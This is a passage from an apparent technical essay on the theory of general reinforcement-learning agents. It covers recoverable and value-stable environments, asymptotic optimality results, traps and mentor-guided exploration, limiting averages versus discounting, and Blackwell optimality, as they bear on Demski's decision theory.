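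An environment is recoverable if, after any possible finite history, some policy still achieves the best upper limiting average (the highest level to which a running average keeps returning) with probability 1. Value-stability also requires fast recovery. Suppose one agent has behaved arbitrarily for k steps and then learns which environment it is in, while another has acted optimally from the start. The first agent must have a policy for which

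P(shortfall over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here d(k, ε) grows more slowly than k, and φ(n, ε) has a finite sum over n. The same d and φ must work for every history of length k. The optimal agent's average must also converge to the best possible average.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy can achieve the best limiting average in all of them. For a countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy can achieve the best upper limiting average, which means its average comes arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often but may be much worse in between. The ladder is recoverable but not value-stable, because an agent that has climbed n rungs needs n steps to get back down.

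Tail-dependence is stricter than recoverability in one respect, because it requires that the agent can recover just by copying the best strategy's remaining moves. This condition fails on the ladder. But Demski's agent doesn't have to recover quickly from experiments, because it knows from LC what each strategy would earn.

Another of Ryabko and Hutter's examples shows that a learner does need fast recovery. In the basic environment, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. In environment number s, b gives 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. To find out whether b will give 2, the agent must spend at least half its time so far on b. In the basic environment, each such test lowers its average reward to ½ or less, but it has to keep testing because s might be larger than any value it has tried. No policy achieves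 the best limiting average in all these environments, although an agent that knew which one it was in could always recover from k bad steps with a loss of at most k.

For environments with permanent effects, they prove the weaker result that, under a similar stability condition, some policy achieves at least the average still attainable after the worst possible finite history. In the problem with two doors, that average is 0.

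### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

Another way to deal with permanent mistakes is to forgive them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent at each step t with the best it could still do from its present position. They use the discounted value

V_t = (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) / (γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …)

where r_t is the reward at step t and the γ's are weights with a finite sum. Let V*_t be the highest value the agent could still achieve. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*_t − V_t tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over steps 1 to n tends to zero.

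Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for the class of all deterministic computable environments and any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal and no computable deterministic policy is even weakly so. With the weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. With geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, they construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. It explores in random bursts of increasing length and is not computable.

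The proof about computable policies uses the trick from the payoff table, an environment that rewards every action except the one the policy would take. The proof about strong optimality compares two environments. In the first, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing "down" three times in a row. The second is identical until the agent has stopped, but after that, three presses of "down" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for "down" from the third press onwards. The agent never discovers this reward because it no longer presses "down" three times in a row. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent gets at most 0.5, while pressing "down" is worth 0.81.

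Randomness helps here too. Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before picking again. They prove that, for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, the expected value of V*_t − V_t tends to zero. This is weaker than strong optimality, because in some environments the agent still makes serious errors infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) answered a question Leike and colleagues had left open, with a randomised agent that achieves strong optimality with probability 1 as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

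Kim and Lee's model-free agent ends up within ε of the optimum. They note that, by Lattimore and Hutter's argument, no deterministic policy can guarantee even this for any ε below ¼.

### Recovery and traps

These results don't guarantee a good long-run average, because an agent that has walked into a trap counts as optimal if it makes the best of the trap. Leike and colleagues therefore add a recoverability condition of their own:

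sup over π of |E[V*_t after the optimal policy] − E[V*_t after π]| → 0

The guarantee requires that the difference between what an agent can expect from step t onward after following the worst policy π and what it can expect after always acting optimally tends to zero as t grows. It also requires that the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and that the distance the agent looks ahead grows more slowly than t. If the expected gap V*_t − V_t between the optimal value and the agent's value also tends to zero, then the agent's total undiscounted shortfall against the best policy over m steps grows more slowly than m, so its average shortfall per step tends to zero.

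Whether this condition holds depends on the weights given to rewards. In the repeated Newcomb's problem where each box depends on the previous choice, an agent that took both boxes last time loses $1 million in the present round and can then recover completely. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the present round has a tenth of the total weight. The mistake then lowers V*_t by $100,000 however large t is, so the condition fails. Leike and colleagues also mention the weights γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes. The loss then shrinks toward zero, from about $5,000 at step 10,000 to about $500 at step 1,000,000, so the condition holds. The problem is tail-dependent whatever the weights, because tail-dependence does not involve discounting.

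Where traps exist, asymptotic optimality can be harmful. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that no course of action brings the agent close to maximal rewards forever. They prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. The event could be the agent's own destruction. The agent has to keep trying everything because, in some computable environment, one more try leads to perfect rewards forever, and an agent that stopped trying would miss them.

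Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask for help. An agent using average decision theory would be even safer in this respect, because it learns from LC what a trap does without having to enter one. But it can still enter a trap that its averages don't yet reflect, as in the problem with the late door.

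### What a limiting average ignores

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing the first N of them changes the average over n rounds by at most N/n, which tends to zero as n grows. So a strategy that earns 0 for a trillion rounds and 1 in every round after that has a higher limiting average than one that always earns 0.9. Infinitely many mistakes can also leave the limiting average unchanged. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that pays 1 and one that pays 0, and takes the option that pays 0 only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes this mistake 20 times in the first million rounds, and its average still tends to 1.

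Discounting from the first round makes early payoffs count. If each payoff counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 100 rounds have 63 per cent of the total weight. A strategy that earns nothing for 1,000 rounds and 1 per round afterwards has a discounted average of γ^1000, where γ is the discount factor. This is almost 0 when γ is 0.99 but about 0.905 when γ is 0.9999, so whether the strategy beats a steady 0.9 depends on how patient the agent is. Impatience is hard to justify in Demski's theory, where n does not represent time. A discounted sum there would describe an agent that thinks it is probably in one of the early rounds.

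Lattimore and Hutter instead discount from step t and let t grow, so early losses vanish in their criterion too. According to Ryabko and Hutter, the limiting average and this discounted value coincide under fairly general conditions, provided both limits exist. If payoffs alternate between 0 and 1, the average tends to ½, but the discounted value for a factor of 0.9 keeps alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53. The discounted value also shows the errors of the agent that errs in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because it drops by at least 1 − γ at each error.

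Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, combines the two approaches. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. By this standard, always earning 1 is better than earning nothing for 1,000 rounds and 1 afterwards, although the two policies have the same limiting average. But the delayed policy beats always earning 0.9, because γ^1000 is above 0.9 for every γ above about 0.9999. Rewards from a finite early stretch can therefore decide between policies with the same limiting average, but they can't outweigh a higher average, however small the difference.

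Blackwell proved that such a policy exists in any decision process with finitely many states and actions, if what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It may not exist in an arbitrary sequence of problems, where the ranking of two strategies with equal averages can keep switching as the discount factor approaches 1. Demski's agent couldn't easily use the refinement anyway, because its margin already makes it indifferent to lasting advantages smaller than ε.

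### Whether a guarantee about the limit is enough

Demski thinks one can hope for little more than convergence under logical uncertainty, and there is a good argument for this view. A logical inductor's early prices may be badly wrong, so an agent that acts on them can choose badly in any finite number of rounds. Nobody can prove from the definition of an inductor alone that the agent will be doing well by round 1,000 or round 1,000,000. Leike and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for unknown environments, where they would prefer finite guarantees but think these are probably impossible without further assumptions.

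Studying the limit can also rule out slow learning as the reason a theory fails. Garrabrant's agent in the hidden-bit problem never finds the best policy, however long it runs, so the theory has a defect that a faster inductor could not fix.

The guarantee still allows almost any behaviour in the rounds that anyone will ever observe. An agent that refuses Omega for the first trillion rounds and then adopts average decision theory satisfies the same theorem. Stronger guarantees need further assumptions, which are often reasonable. Hutter and Poland get a definite rate by assuming bounded payoffs and unpredictable noise, and Arora and colleagues get one for environments with a short memory. If the digits of pi behave like coin tosses, an agent in Omega's game needs only a few rounds. Whether one can guarantee more than a limit therefore depends on what one is willing to assume about the problem.

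A sensible agent can also fail to be asymptotically optimal, since that test concerns only the limit. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with one option that always pays ½ and another that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to that step never coming. If it tries the second option at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the option will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the certain ½ and never tries the second option again. If that option starts to pay at step 200, the agent misses half of what it could earn from then on, so it is not asymptotically optimal, even though stopping was the right decision given what it knew.

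The hardest objection for Demski comes from his own view that the average is only a means of doing well on the problem at hand. If the rounds are independent and payoffs are bounded, the theorem would still hold for an agent that chose badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever. Each of those rounds is a separate decision problem, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a good choice in any of them.
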